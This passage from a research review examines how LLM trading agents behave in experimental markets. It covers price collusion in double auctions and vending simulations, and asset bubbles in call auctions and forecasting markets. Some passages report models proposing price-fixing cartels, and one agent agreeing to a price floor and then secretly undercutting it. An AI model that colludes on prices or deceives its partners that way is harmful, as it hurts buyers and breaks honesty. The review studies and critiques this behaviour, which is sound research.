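*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* compares prices with and without a communication channel between agents. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on an online forum, lacks that comparison and relies on the agents' messages as evidence of collusion. In the forum study, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, with each trade priced at the midpoint of the matched bid and ask. Agents could message anyone, publicly or privately, or stay silent. They were prompted to maximize profit, and nothing in the prompts suggested coordination, but they were told that others were responsible for risk checks.

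OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 75 percent for Grok 4 and 71 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 23 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta. Some messages were clear attempts to collude. A Grok 4 seller proposed a minimum ask and asked the others to agree, and in another game one proposed taking turns at the best trades.

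Other high scores are harder to accept. When the researchers stopped sellers from messaging one another, o3 still gave a 9 to a Claude Opus 4 agent that had agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40, the buyer would bid 64, and they would trade at 52. A buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is ordinary bargaining. A DeepSeek V3 agent also got a 9 for making deals with a buyer below the other sellers' price floors, as a competitive seller would. The study doesn't compare prices with those in a version without chat, so it shows that many mid-2025 models would propose price-fixing, but not that buyers paid more.

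Newer models still make such proposals. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage vending machines and can email their competitors. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models did. The next month, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

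Agents that agree on a high price may not keep to it, however. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

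### Too high compared with what?

Struski and colleagues object to how these studies infer collusion. Their own traders missed the competitive price even though they couldn't communicate, so a high price may only reflect poor bargaining.

The same doubt applies to small price cuts. Agrawal and colleagues treat a seller's one-cent cut in a stalled market as a possible signal that it wants to cooperate. But agents in Struski and colleagues' market usually used one-cent steps to take the lead from a rival, and Sol's one-cent cut broke a cartel. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a price cut's purpose from its size.

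How much damage the objection does depends on the comparison. Let C be the theoretical price, N the average price without a channel and P the average price with one. Then:

P − C = (N − C) + (P − N)

The first term on the right is the error traders make even without talking, and the second is what the channel adds. Comparing P with C mixes the two. If a study runs the market both with and without the channel, it can measure P − N directly, because the traders' usual error cancels out.

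With Agrawal and colleagues' benchmark of $90, the numbers are 0.52 = −2.29 + 2.81. Sellers without a channel traded below the benchmark (−2.29), so comparing the prices of sellers who had one with theory would have shown a gap of only 0.52 and made the channel look almost harmless. The objection is right about the method, but here the error understates the channel's effect of 2.81 rather than producing a false one.

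Another flaw in the $90 benchmark is that it is only the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each offer one, so every price in that range is a competitive equilibrium. Even the $96.26 that sellers got under threat falls within that range. The treatments changed how buyers and sellers split the gains from trade, but comparing prices with $90 cannot show that the sellers colluded.

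The objection also doesn't undermine the contrast between Fish and colleagues' two prompts or their experiment with replaced notes, because both compare GPT-4 with itself. Inferring collusion from a price above 1.47 needs more support, since GPT-4 might have priced too high for some other reason.

### Sellers with no reason to collude

Testing whether AI sellers are colluding requires a baseline of sellers who have no reason to coordinate. Running the experiment without messages isn't enough, because sellers may coordinate through their prices alone.

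Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how far ahead the agents were told to look. Fear of a price war should keep a seller from undercutting only if it cares about later profits. Pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents with a short horizon priced at about the competitive level, while pairs with a long horizon settled 22 percent above it. This is the best available answer to Struski and colleagues, because it shows that the model can find the competitive price when its horizon is short. With five sellers the markup fell to 3 percent, as one would expect of a cartel, which is harder to hold together with more members. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21 percent).

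In the same test, GPT-4's prices barely changed. When Fish and colleagues told it that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, its average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Either the instruction was too weak or something other than the prospect of later profit kept GPT-4's prices high.

Simple programs are another baseline, and some of them also price high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyzes sellers that estimate demand from their own past sales, ignore their competitors and charge whatever price looks best. Their prices can end up above the competitive level without punishment, communication or coordination. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer.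 Of the 21 pairings that left out an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But two copies of UCB, each learning only from its own profit, stayed close to the price ceiling. A single program is therefore a poor baseline, because the choice of program could determine whether AI sellers are judged to be colluding.

Punishment of a rival's price cut seems to be better evidence of collusion, but it is easy to misidentify, because a seller that responds with its own cut may just be charging what is now the most profitable price. To separate the two, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, forced one seller to cut its price and recorded the rival's response. They then subtracted the response of a program that only maximizes current profit. When rivals could see the cut, that program's response accounted for a third to a half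 of the apparent punishment.

Their main experiment also shows that high prices do not require punishment. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomized whether sellers kept the same rival or switched among several. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose about as much when sellers couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't retaliate. These sellers set prices using Q-learning, so only the method, not the size of the effects, applies to language models.

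### What a sound test needs

A double auction test should start with reservation prices that give a single equilibrium, as the cards in Smith's experiments do. The same agents should then trade with and without a channel for messages. A third version could deliver messages copied from an unrelated session, to separate the effect of a shared plan from the effect of simply having a channel. Random traders and agents that care only about the current round, trading under the same rules, would show where prices settle when nobody is being strategic.

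Researchers should also decide what counts as a collusive message before they read any. One workable rule would count a message only if a seller proposes a minimum price to another seller, the other accepts, and both keep to it in the next round even though undercutting would have been profitable. Under this rule, a seller's deal with a buyer would not count, and Sol's $2.15 floor would count as a failed attempt. Whoever applies the rule should not know which version of the market the messages come from. Agrawal and colleagues showed that their judge gives nearly the same scores when it rereads a round, but a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, a seller that has just read a message about holding firm will probably mention it in its reasoning, which could raise its score even if it then undercuts.

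With ten sessions per version, the margin of error on the price difference was about $3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so reducing it to $1 would take about 90 sessions per version.

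## Do AI traders create price bubbles when they can calculate what an asset is worth?

Traders in the double auctions above could each see only their own reservation price, so they had to find the right market price together. In the asset market experiment, every trader can calculate what a share is worth, yet people often pay far more. Two studies of LLM agents in this market reached opposite conclusions. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found prices near the textbook value, while *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found bubbles and trading habits like those of people.

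### The market in which people produce bubbles

Williams, Suchanek and Smith published the original experiment in 1988. In its standard version, each dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, so the average dividend is 24 cents and a share's value falls from $3.60 to 24 cents over 15 periods. Traders start with three shares and $2.25, two shares and $5.85, or one share and $9.45, each worth $13.05 in total. A cautious trader may want to exchange some risky shares for cash, but the only good reason to pay more than a share's value is the hope of reselling it for more.

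In markets with human traders, prices typically start below $3.60, rise above the asset's value within a few periods, stay high while the value falls, and crash near the end. This happened in 14 of 22 markets in the 1988 study. Bubbles were less common when the traders had done the experiment before, but they still occurred.

The 1988 study also tested what moves the price from one period to the next, using this equation:

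Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ = α + β(Bₜ₋₁ − Oₜ₋₁)

Here P is the average price, B is the number of bids and O is the number of offers to sell. If bids and offers balance, a price that follows the value should drop by one average dividend, so α should be −24 cents. A positive β means the price rises after a period with more bids than offers. The human data supported both predictions. Williams, Suchanek and Smith took the surplus of bids as a sign that traders expected to profit from rising prices.

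### A share whose value never changes

Both AI studies use a variant in which a share's value stays the same. A share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash each period, with equal probability, so the average dividend is 0.7. Cash earns 5 percent interest per period. After the last period, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

To see why the value is constant, start at the end. Just before the last dividend, a share will bring in 0.7 on average plus the 14 from the buyback. Cash held instead would grow by 5 percent, so the share is worth

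(0.7 + 14) / 1.05 = 14.

One period earlier, the owner expects the same sum, a dividend of 0.7 plus a share worth 14, and this holds for every period back to the first. Without the buyback price, a share's value would fall from 10.76 at the start of a 30-period market to 0.67 before the last dividend.

The interest rate also determines when it makes sense to pay more than 14. Someone who buys at price p does at least as well as by holding cash if the next price p′ satisfies

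p′ − 14 ≥ 1.05 × (p − 14).

A trader who buys at 20 therefore needs to expect a price of at least 20.30 in the next period. In the last period there is no next buyer, so a share bought for 20 returns 14.70 on average, while the same cash would have grown to 21. If every trader foresees this, no one should overpay in the last period, so no one should overpay in the period before it, and so on back to the first. But a trader who expects others to keep buying for a while can still hope to sell in time.

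The two designs test different abilities. If traders in the declining-value market keep paying $3.60, the correct price in the first period, they will be paying two and a half times the asset's value by the tenth, so inertia alone creates a bubble. With a constant value of 14, traders who keep paying 14 are correct in every period. An agent can also do well in the constant-value market by repeating a number from its instructions, whereas in the declining-value market it would have to recalculate the value each period, or at least read a new one. Tucker, Xu and Zhang, who study communication among human traders, likewise class the constant value as simple and the decreasing one as moderately complex.

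Few researchers, if any, have run LLM agents in the declining-value market. Ouyang and Sui deliberately removed the decline and list changing values as an open question. The AI results therefore come from the easier task and aren't directly comparable to the bubbles of 1988. The right comparison is with human markets where the asset's value is constant, and Henning and colleagues ran 19 of those.

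### Prices close to 14

Henning and colleagues tested six models, running three markets for each with 20 agents that all used the same model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and each market had three practice periods followed by 30 real ones. Henning and Camerer later discussed this experiment as a case where AI agents failed to reproduce the price path seen in human markets.

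The market was a call auction, in which all agents submit their orders for the period at once and the program sets the single price at which the most shares trade. Agents could not borrow, and they could not sell shares they did not own. They also forecast the price for the current period and for two, five and ten periods ahead, and earned a bonus for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. They kept one file of plans and one of insights.

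The human markets had about 18 participants each, some in a Caltech laboratory and others online. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared distance of the price from 14) and its square root, a typical error in units of cash. The last column shows how closely the shape of each model's price path followed the average human path, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Traders | Average price | Mean squared error | Typical error | Correlation with human prices |
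|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 3.10 | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 15.17 | 5.69 | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 17.33 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 26.37 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People | 31.31 | 429.80 | 20.7 | |

On average, people paid more than twice what a share was worth, and in one market the price reached 102. No model came near that. The agents could have afforded such prices, because interest and dividends raise the average agent's cash from 100 to about 618 over 30 periods, or roughly 155 for every share in the market.

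Only two of the six models stayed within about one unit of 14, however. Grok-2's markets had a bubble and a crash. Mistral Large's had a smaller bubble, and the price then fell below 14. GPT-3.5's price rose and never came back down, which also happened in a few human markets. (The figures for GPT-3.5 do not fit together. An average price of 16.48 with the reported standard deviation of 0.92 implies a mean squared error of about 7, so Grok-2 may have been the least accurate.)

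Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents made the opposite mistake and let the price fall as low as 7 before it recovered. Fear of risk can't explain this, because a share bought at 7 pays an average dividend of 10 percent per period, twice the interest on cash, and the experimenter will buy it back for double the price. Henning and colleagues suspect that the model did not fully understand the task.

The agents' forecasts were less sensible than their prices. GPT-4o's agents expected an average price of 17.06 ten periods ahead, although their market averaged 14.94 and everyone knew the shares would end at 14. GPT-3.5's expected 25.28. These agents predicted a rise that never came, which raises the question of why they didn't buy more shares to profit from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten-period forecasts were much more accurate, averaging 15.13.

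Part of the gap between people and models may come from the different conditions they traded under. People had 20 seconds to enter their orders and 30 seconds for their forecasts, and they had to choose between lotteries after every period. The agents had no time limit and no lotteries. People were therefore acting in a hurry, and it's unclear how much of their typical error of 20.7 would remain if they had time to think.

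Henning and colleagues also ran three "battle royale" markets with four agents from each of the six models. Prices in two of them stayed near 14. The third had a clear bubble, though smaller than people usually produce, and trading picked up near the end, as it does in human markets. The mean squared error across the three markets was 5.86.

Mistral Large's agents finished richest, with an average of 689.56, and Grok-2's finished poorest, with 668.51. Trading only moves cash and shares between agents, so the overall average of about 679 is roughly what an agent would have had without trading, and Mistral Large's agents beat it by less than 2 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents came second even though they had seemed confused when trading only among themselves, and GPT-4o's came second to last. Three markets are too few to rank the models reliably, but these results don't support the idea that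 agents who price correctly among themselves also earn more among others.

### Fourteen models, from no error to large bubbles

Ouyang and Sui kept the dividend, the interest rate, the buyback and the call auction, but shortened the market to 20 periods. They tested 14 models in markets of 20 identical agents.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
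| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cogito V2 671B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Grok 3 | 3.09 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.62 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.46 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.33 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.60 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.69 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 105.99 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.83 | 10.7 |

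Model size doesn't explain the order. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but one is at the bottom of the table and the other is near the top, so the difference must come from how Meta trained the later version. The two GPT-4o models do fit Wang, Xu and Zhang's finding that larger models trade less like people, since the smaller one did far worse. Newer models aren't always better either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet strayed further from 14 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about the agents that people would use for trading now.

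More deliberate reasoning may reduce speculation somewhat. Ouyang and Sui cite *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (Cartea and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simpler game where traders decide one after another whether to join a bubble. Greater reasoning effort reduced the models' speculation in that game but did not eliminate it.

The near-perfect scores may not come from actual trades. Ouyang and Sui also measured how much the value of the agents' portfolios differed within a market. For DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, this variance was 0.0000. All the agents start with the same cash and shares and receive the same dividends, so only trading can make their portfolios differ. These agents therefore traded very little, if at all. When no bid meets an ask, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask as the market price. If the best bid is 13 and the best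 ask is 15, for example, the reported price is 14 and the market gets a perfect score even though no shares were sold.

This is still consistent with theory, because identical traders who agree on a share's value have no reason to trade. But it is a weaker result than a busy market where the price stays at 14. A model that always bids a little less than 14 and asks a little more would pass the test, whether or not it could resist a rising price.

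### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more closely on the size of the bubbles than their conclusions suggest. The average mean squared error of the 14 models is about 25, similar to that of GPT-3.5 in the earlier study and far below the human figure of 430. Even Llama 3.1 70B's typical error of 10.7 is about half the typical human error. Henning and colleagues compared agents with people and called the agents rational. Ouyang and Sui looked mainly at whether prices rise and fall in the same pattern as human prices, so a small bubble counts as much as a big one.

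They also counted any price above 14 as a bubble. The program rounds trading prices down to whole numbers, so the lowest price that counts is 15. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both averaged nearly 15 in markets that Henning and colleagues considered rational.

Averaging across models can also mislead. Ouyang and Sui's average price over all models and markets rises above 14 in the early periods, peaks and then falls. But the two worst models account for more than 60 percent of the total error in the table, and six of the 14 models stayed within about half a unit of a price of 14, so the average curve may not describe any actual market. The earlier study's main result has a similar weakness, since four of its six models missed the value by much more than the other two did.

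None of this explains why the two models that appear in both studies had such different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error was 0.54 in one study and 18.46 in the other, and GPT-4o's was 0.79 and 27.60. The method of calculation can explain only a little of the gap. Henning and colleagues seem to have averaged the price paths of the three markets before calculating the error, which lets deviations in different markets partly cancel. Recalculating the error from their average prices and standard deviations gives 1.4 for Claude and 1.6 for GPT-4o, still less than a tenth of the other study's figures.

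Ouyang and Sui's agents had less to calculate than Henning and colleagues' agents, yet they made larger mistakes. Henning and colleagues told agents about the dividends, the interest and the buyback, and left them to work out what a share was worth before the end. Ouyang and Sui told each agent that it was a "rational, profit-maximizing participant" and that the value was exactly 14 at all times.

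Several other differences might be responsible. Henning and colleagues limited the orders in each period to a range of prices, which for people was within 20 percent of the last market price. Ouyang and Sui's instructions require only that prices be positive, so a few extreme orders could move their market much further. Their prompt also shows the agent just the last three periods of market history, in which a short run of rising prices may look like a trend. And a name such as GPT-4o covers several versions that OpenAI released over time. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Until somebody does, it isn't safe to conclude either that Claude 3.5 Sonnet prices assets rationally or that it produces bubbles.

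### Do the agents think like human investors?

Ouyang and Sui's larger claim is about the behavior behind the prices. They combined data from all their models and looked for habits that researchers have documented in human investors.

The first is extrapolation, the belief that a recent price change will continue. After a 10 percent rise, the agents forecast a further rise of about 4 to 6 percent over the next ten periods, when the known value of 14 should have led them to expect a fall. More recent price changes generally influenced the forecasts more than older ones. Extrapolation is consistent with GPT-4o's overoptimistic forecasts in the earlier study, and it is the best supported of the parallels with people. It probably doesn't apply equally to all the models. If a market never leaves 14, there are no price changes to extrapolate, so the estimate must come mostly from the models that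 produce bubbles. In a market where prices do keep rising for a while, extrapolating is also a good way to win the forecasting bonus.

The agents also acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors do. When an agent's forecast return for the current period was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui point out that a language model's forecast becomes part of the text from which it generates its next output. In their response format, agents give their forecasts before their orders, which may partly explain the close link. Having agents give their orders first would be an easy way to check.

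A third habit is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents whose shares had gained were 1.6 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how Ouyang and Sui measured gains. They compared the latest price with what the agent had paid, and treated the four original shares as bought at 14. An agent that had never bought a share therefore showed a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is also when a rational trader should sell. Controlling for the agents' forecasts removes some of this problem, but a cleaner test would use only shares that agents bought at other prices.

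Two market-wide patterns also matched human markets. Trading volume was higher when the agents' forecasts differed more, and the price tended to rise after periods with more bids than offers, as in 1988. Because the asset's value is constant here, the price should not change when bids equal offers, so α should be zero instead of −24 cents. The estimates of α were between 0.03 and 0.05, a slight upward drift. The estimated effect of excess bids, β, fell by about a third once the analysis allowed for the usual rise and fall over the 20 periods, but it remained clearly positive.

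To study the agents' motives, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score each agent's notes for 20 ways of thinking that economists have linked to bubbles. When the price was above 14, the notes scored 0.21 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on buying to resell at a better price and 0.18 higher on following trends. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents often know a share is overpriced and buy it anyway.

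Some agents probably did speculate. But the judge's instructions included the current price relative to the value and the recent returns, which revealed whether the notes came from a bubble and may have biased the judge toward finding speculation in them. A judge without that information would give a fairer score. Some of the difference between bubbles and other periods also comes from the topic, because an agent can hardly discuss selling an overpriced share to somebody else when shares aren't overpriced.

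### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

To go beyond correlations, Ouyang and Sui added an instruction to every agent's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of the 20 ways of thinking. Without any such instruction, the price averaged 16.96. These are some of the averages with it:

| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
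| Following price trends instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

(Ouyang and Sui describe some of the changes as changes in the way of thinking itself. The baseline is 16.96 for all 20, however, and they compare the figures with the fundamental value, so these must be prices.)

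Adding one instruction to the prompt can change the price substantially. Encouraging any of four of the 20 tendencies raised the price by a statistically significant amount, while encouraging fear of losses almost completely removed the bubble. Encouraging extrapolation also raised the average price, but the results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance.

It doesn't follow that these ways of thinking caused the original bubbles, because an agent that rides a bubble when told to is only showing that it follows instructions. The belief that "this time is different" had the largest effect, yet in the agents' notes it was no more common during bubbles than at other times. The instruction introduced an idea that had played no visible part before.

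The discouraging prompts have a related problem because they also direct the agent's attention to fundamentals, statistics and risk. For instance, discouraging claims to private information lowered the price to 14.98, about as much as discouraging overreaction to recent news did, even though nobody in this market has private information. Both prompts plausibly worked through their shared advice to pay attention to fundamentals. Adding that advice alone, with no mention of any bias, would show how much the rest of the prompt contributes.

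Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents, as "cognitive guardrails". Their results make this look promising when every agent gets the same prompt, the only case they tested. If other traders keep chasing the trend, an agent that sticks to the fundamental value will sell early and miss the rest of the rise, and its owner will be tempted to remove the instruction. An experiment that put the guardrail in only some prompts would show how strong that temptation is.

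### Bubbles without psychology

A bubble can also arise among traders that have no beliefs, forecasts or plans to resell. In 2006 the economists John Duffy and Utku Ünver adapted Gode and Sunder's random traders to the declining-value market. Their "near-zero-intelligence" programs offer to trade at a weighted average of the previous period's average price and a random number between zero and some multiple of the share's current value. As the market goes on, the programs become less likely to buy and more likely to sell. Duffy and Ünver chose the weights to fit human data, and the programs then produced bubbles and crashes like those in the laboratory.

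A simplified calculation shows where the bubble comes from. Give the previous price a weight of 0.85 and let the random number range up to four times the current value, so that it averages twice the value. If V is the current value, the average price the programs name is

pₜ = 0.85 × pₜ₋₁ + 0.15 × 2Vₜ.

The calculation starts from zero because there is no earlier price. The first average is $1.08, far below the value of $3.60. The random numbers then raise the average each period, and it passes the falling value in the fourth period ($3.05 against $2.88). It peaks at $3.73 in the eighth period, when a share is worth $1.92. After that the falling value lowers the price, slowly at first, and the growing reluctance to buy makes the fall steeper at the end. The weighted average thus produces a low start, a long rise and a late fall, which are the main features of the human price path.

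The shape of a price curve is poor evidence of momentum chasing, overconfidence or deliberate speculation, because a program with none of these can produce the same curve. The programs aren't entirely neutral, since their designers chose a price range that reaches well above the asset's value, and a strong pull toward the last price is a crude form of the inertia that psychologists study in people. The programs' results also don't prove that human traders behave this way.

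The argument is weaker when the asset's value is constant. If V stays at 14, the same formula gives a price that climbs toward 28, much like GPT-3.5's rise without a crash. Only the growing reluctance to buy could make the price fall. Simple averaging therefore explains a full bubble and crash in the AI studies, such as Grok-2's, somewhat less well than it would explain the same curve in the original market.

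Ouyang and Sui rightly did not rely on the price curve alone. Researchers could check the rest of their evidence by running Duffy and Ünver's programs in the same call auction and analyzing the trades in the same way. If the programs also appeared to sell their winners, or if their surplus of bids also predicted the next price, those patterns would be weak evidence about how a language model thinks. The forecasts and notes would still count as evidence, because the programs produce neither.

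The same programs would be useful in the missing experiment, in which LLM agents would trade a share whose value declines. In some markets, every prompt could state the share's current value, as the 1988 experimenters did for people. In others, the prompts could give only the dividends and the number of periods left. An agent that overpays only in the second kind of market has trouble with the calculation. If an agent overpays in both, it does so even when told the value, and its forecasts would show whether it expects to resell at a higher price.

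## What happens when different models trade in the same market?

In most of the markets described so far, all the AI traders ran on the same model. Real markets will probably mix models, because banks and private investors buy them from different companies. Traders with different habits might correct one another's mistakes, or they might destabilize a market that some of them would have kept stable on their own. Henning and colleagues ran three mixed markets and saw one clear bubble, but three markets are too few to support a conclusion. The fullest evidence comes from an experimental design in which the participants don't trade.

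### A market built from forecasts

In a learning-to-forecast market, participants only predict prices, and a program computes the price from their predictions. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, ran the version that researchers later gave to many different language models. Six people act as advisers to pension funds for 50 periods. They know that cash earns 5 percent per period and that a share pays an average dividend of 3, so they can work out its fundamental value, 3 / 0.05 = 60. A higher forecast makes an adviser's fund want more shares, and the program sets the price at

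pₜ = (F + 3) / 1.05,

where F is the average of the six forecasts for the next period, t + 1. The participants don't see this formula or one another's forecasts.

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is 98.10, so even a shared forecast far above 60 turns out to be nearly accurate. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the reward falls with the square of the error until it reaches zero at an error of 7. If the group keeps forecasting 100, each member is off by 1.90 and still earns about 1,204 points per period, or 93 percent of the maximum.

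Rising prices are harder to stop, because forecasts that simply extend a trend can make it steeper. Suppose the last two known prices are 60 and 64, and everyone expects further rises of 4 per period. Participants have to forecast two periods past the last known price, so they forecast 72. That forecast sets the price of the period in between at (72 + 3) / 1.05 = 71.43, although a steady rise would have put it at 68. Participants now see a rise of 7.43, forecast 86.29 and get a price of 85.03.

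Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, simulated milder versions of this rule. When forecasters add 0.4 times the latest price change to the latest price, the market returns to 60. When they add 1.3 times the change, it swings further and further away. (The example above adds twice the change.)

Five of the six human groups in the 2008 experiment produced large bubbles, with prices up to about fifteen times the fundamental value. Prices rose until participants tried to forecast more than 1,000 and learned that the program did not allow it, and then they crashed. One reckless person could in principle push a group of six into a bubble, so Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32. Six of their seven groups had large bubbles, which formed faster than those in the smaller groups.

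### Early runs with one model at a time

The first language models tested in this kind of market reacted less strongly than people, or at least more slowly. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a related design from 2009, with six agents running the same model in each market. In that design, participants forecast only one period past the last known price, which weakens the acceleration, and the program adds a little random noise.

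That design has two versions. The asset version uses the formula above. The crop version uses pₜ = (123 − F) / 1.05, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, which brings the price down. If everyone in the crop version forecasts 100, the price is about 22, so the forecasters see immediately that they were wrong. People usually reach 60 in this version within ten periods. When the agents could see their last three answers, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the asset version, GPT-4's price settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5's drifted far above it and came back only slowly.

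Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated the forecasting rule that each participant seemed to follow, and the agents' rules were more alike than the people's. Copies of a model still differ slightly, and those differences can reverse a price trend. One long price rise in the GPT-3.5 markets ended when a single agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it still predicted a further increase in its written reasoning.

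Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Spirits* that Muntoni's *AI expectations and market stability* (2025) also found older models less prone to bubbles than people. These results suggested that AI forecasters would stabilize a market. Saxena and colleagues suspected that the markets appeared stable because the studies had tested too few models, and too few of them together in the same market.

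### Fifteen models, each on its own

Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 experiment with 15 models, using the instructions written for people and adding a required answer format. Each market had six agents, all running the same model. Each agent saw the full price history, its own past forecasts and its last two answers. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. They report overpricing as a multiple of the fundamental value, and the table converts these multiples into prices.

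| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2008 | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
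| OLMO3-7B-Instruct | 20 | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0% | 65 | 78 | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17 | 0% | 65 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 0% | 61 | 67 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| Gemma3-27B | 18 | 0% | 58 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The last column comes from a standard test of forecasts. For each agent, the researchers fitted the line

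price = α₀ + α₁ × forecast.

An unbiased forecaster has α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1, and a forecaster whose values differ significantly from these makes systematic errors. Seven models produced no bubble but had mostly biased forecasters. GPT-4.1 is one of them, although its markets averaged exactly 60. Only GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models behaved roughly like the rational forecasters in the theory.

Theory allows one kind of bubble, in which everyone's forecast can be right and the gap between the price and 60 grows by exactly the interest rate, 5 percent per period. Four of the five human bubbles grew significantly faster than that, as did nearly all of Qwen3-14B's and all of o3-mini's. Only one in six of o3's did.

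Qwen3-14B resembles people most closely in how often it produces bubbles and how large they are, but its bubbles rise faster and deflate more slowly. Human bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and then lost half their height in about 3. Qwen3-14B's took fewer than 7 periods to peak and almost 9 to fall by half.

### Clever enough to follow a trend

Saxena and colleagues explain the pattern by a model's capability and how boldly it extends a trend. They measured capability with three tests covering mathematics, science and coding. To measure boldness, they showed every model the same six gently rising prices and asked it to forecast the price two periods ahead. The weakest models forecast too timidly to start a bubble, and the most capable ones mostly calculated 60 and stayed there. Bubbles came from models of middling capability that forecast boldly.

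The explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted two properties to 15 models after seeing the results. The boldness measure also closely resembles the task it is supposed to explain, because a model that extends a rising series steeply in a test will do the same in the market.

Qwen3-14B provides better evidence, since the reasoning it writes before answering can be turned on or off. All 20 markets had bubbles with reasoning on, but none of 40 did with it off, even though 90 percent of the agents were still biased. With reasoning still off, the researchers added a prompt that recommended quadratic, exponential and similar methods for extending trends, and bubbles appeared in 52 percent of 40 runs. Reasoning therefore made this model more likely to produce bubbles, apparently because it led to steeper extrapolation.

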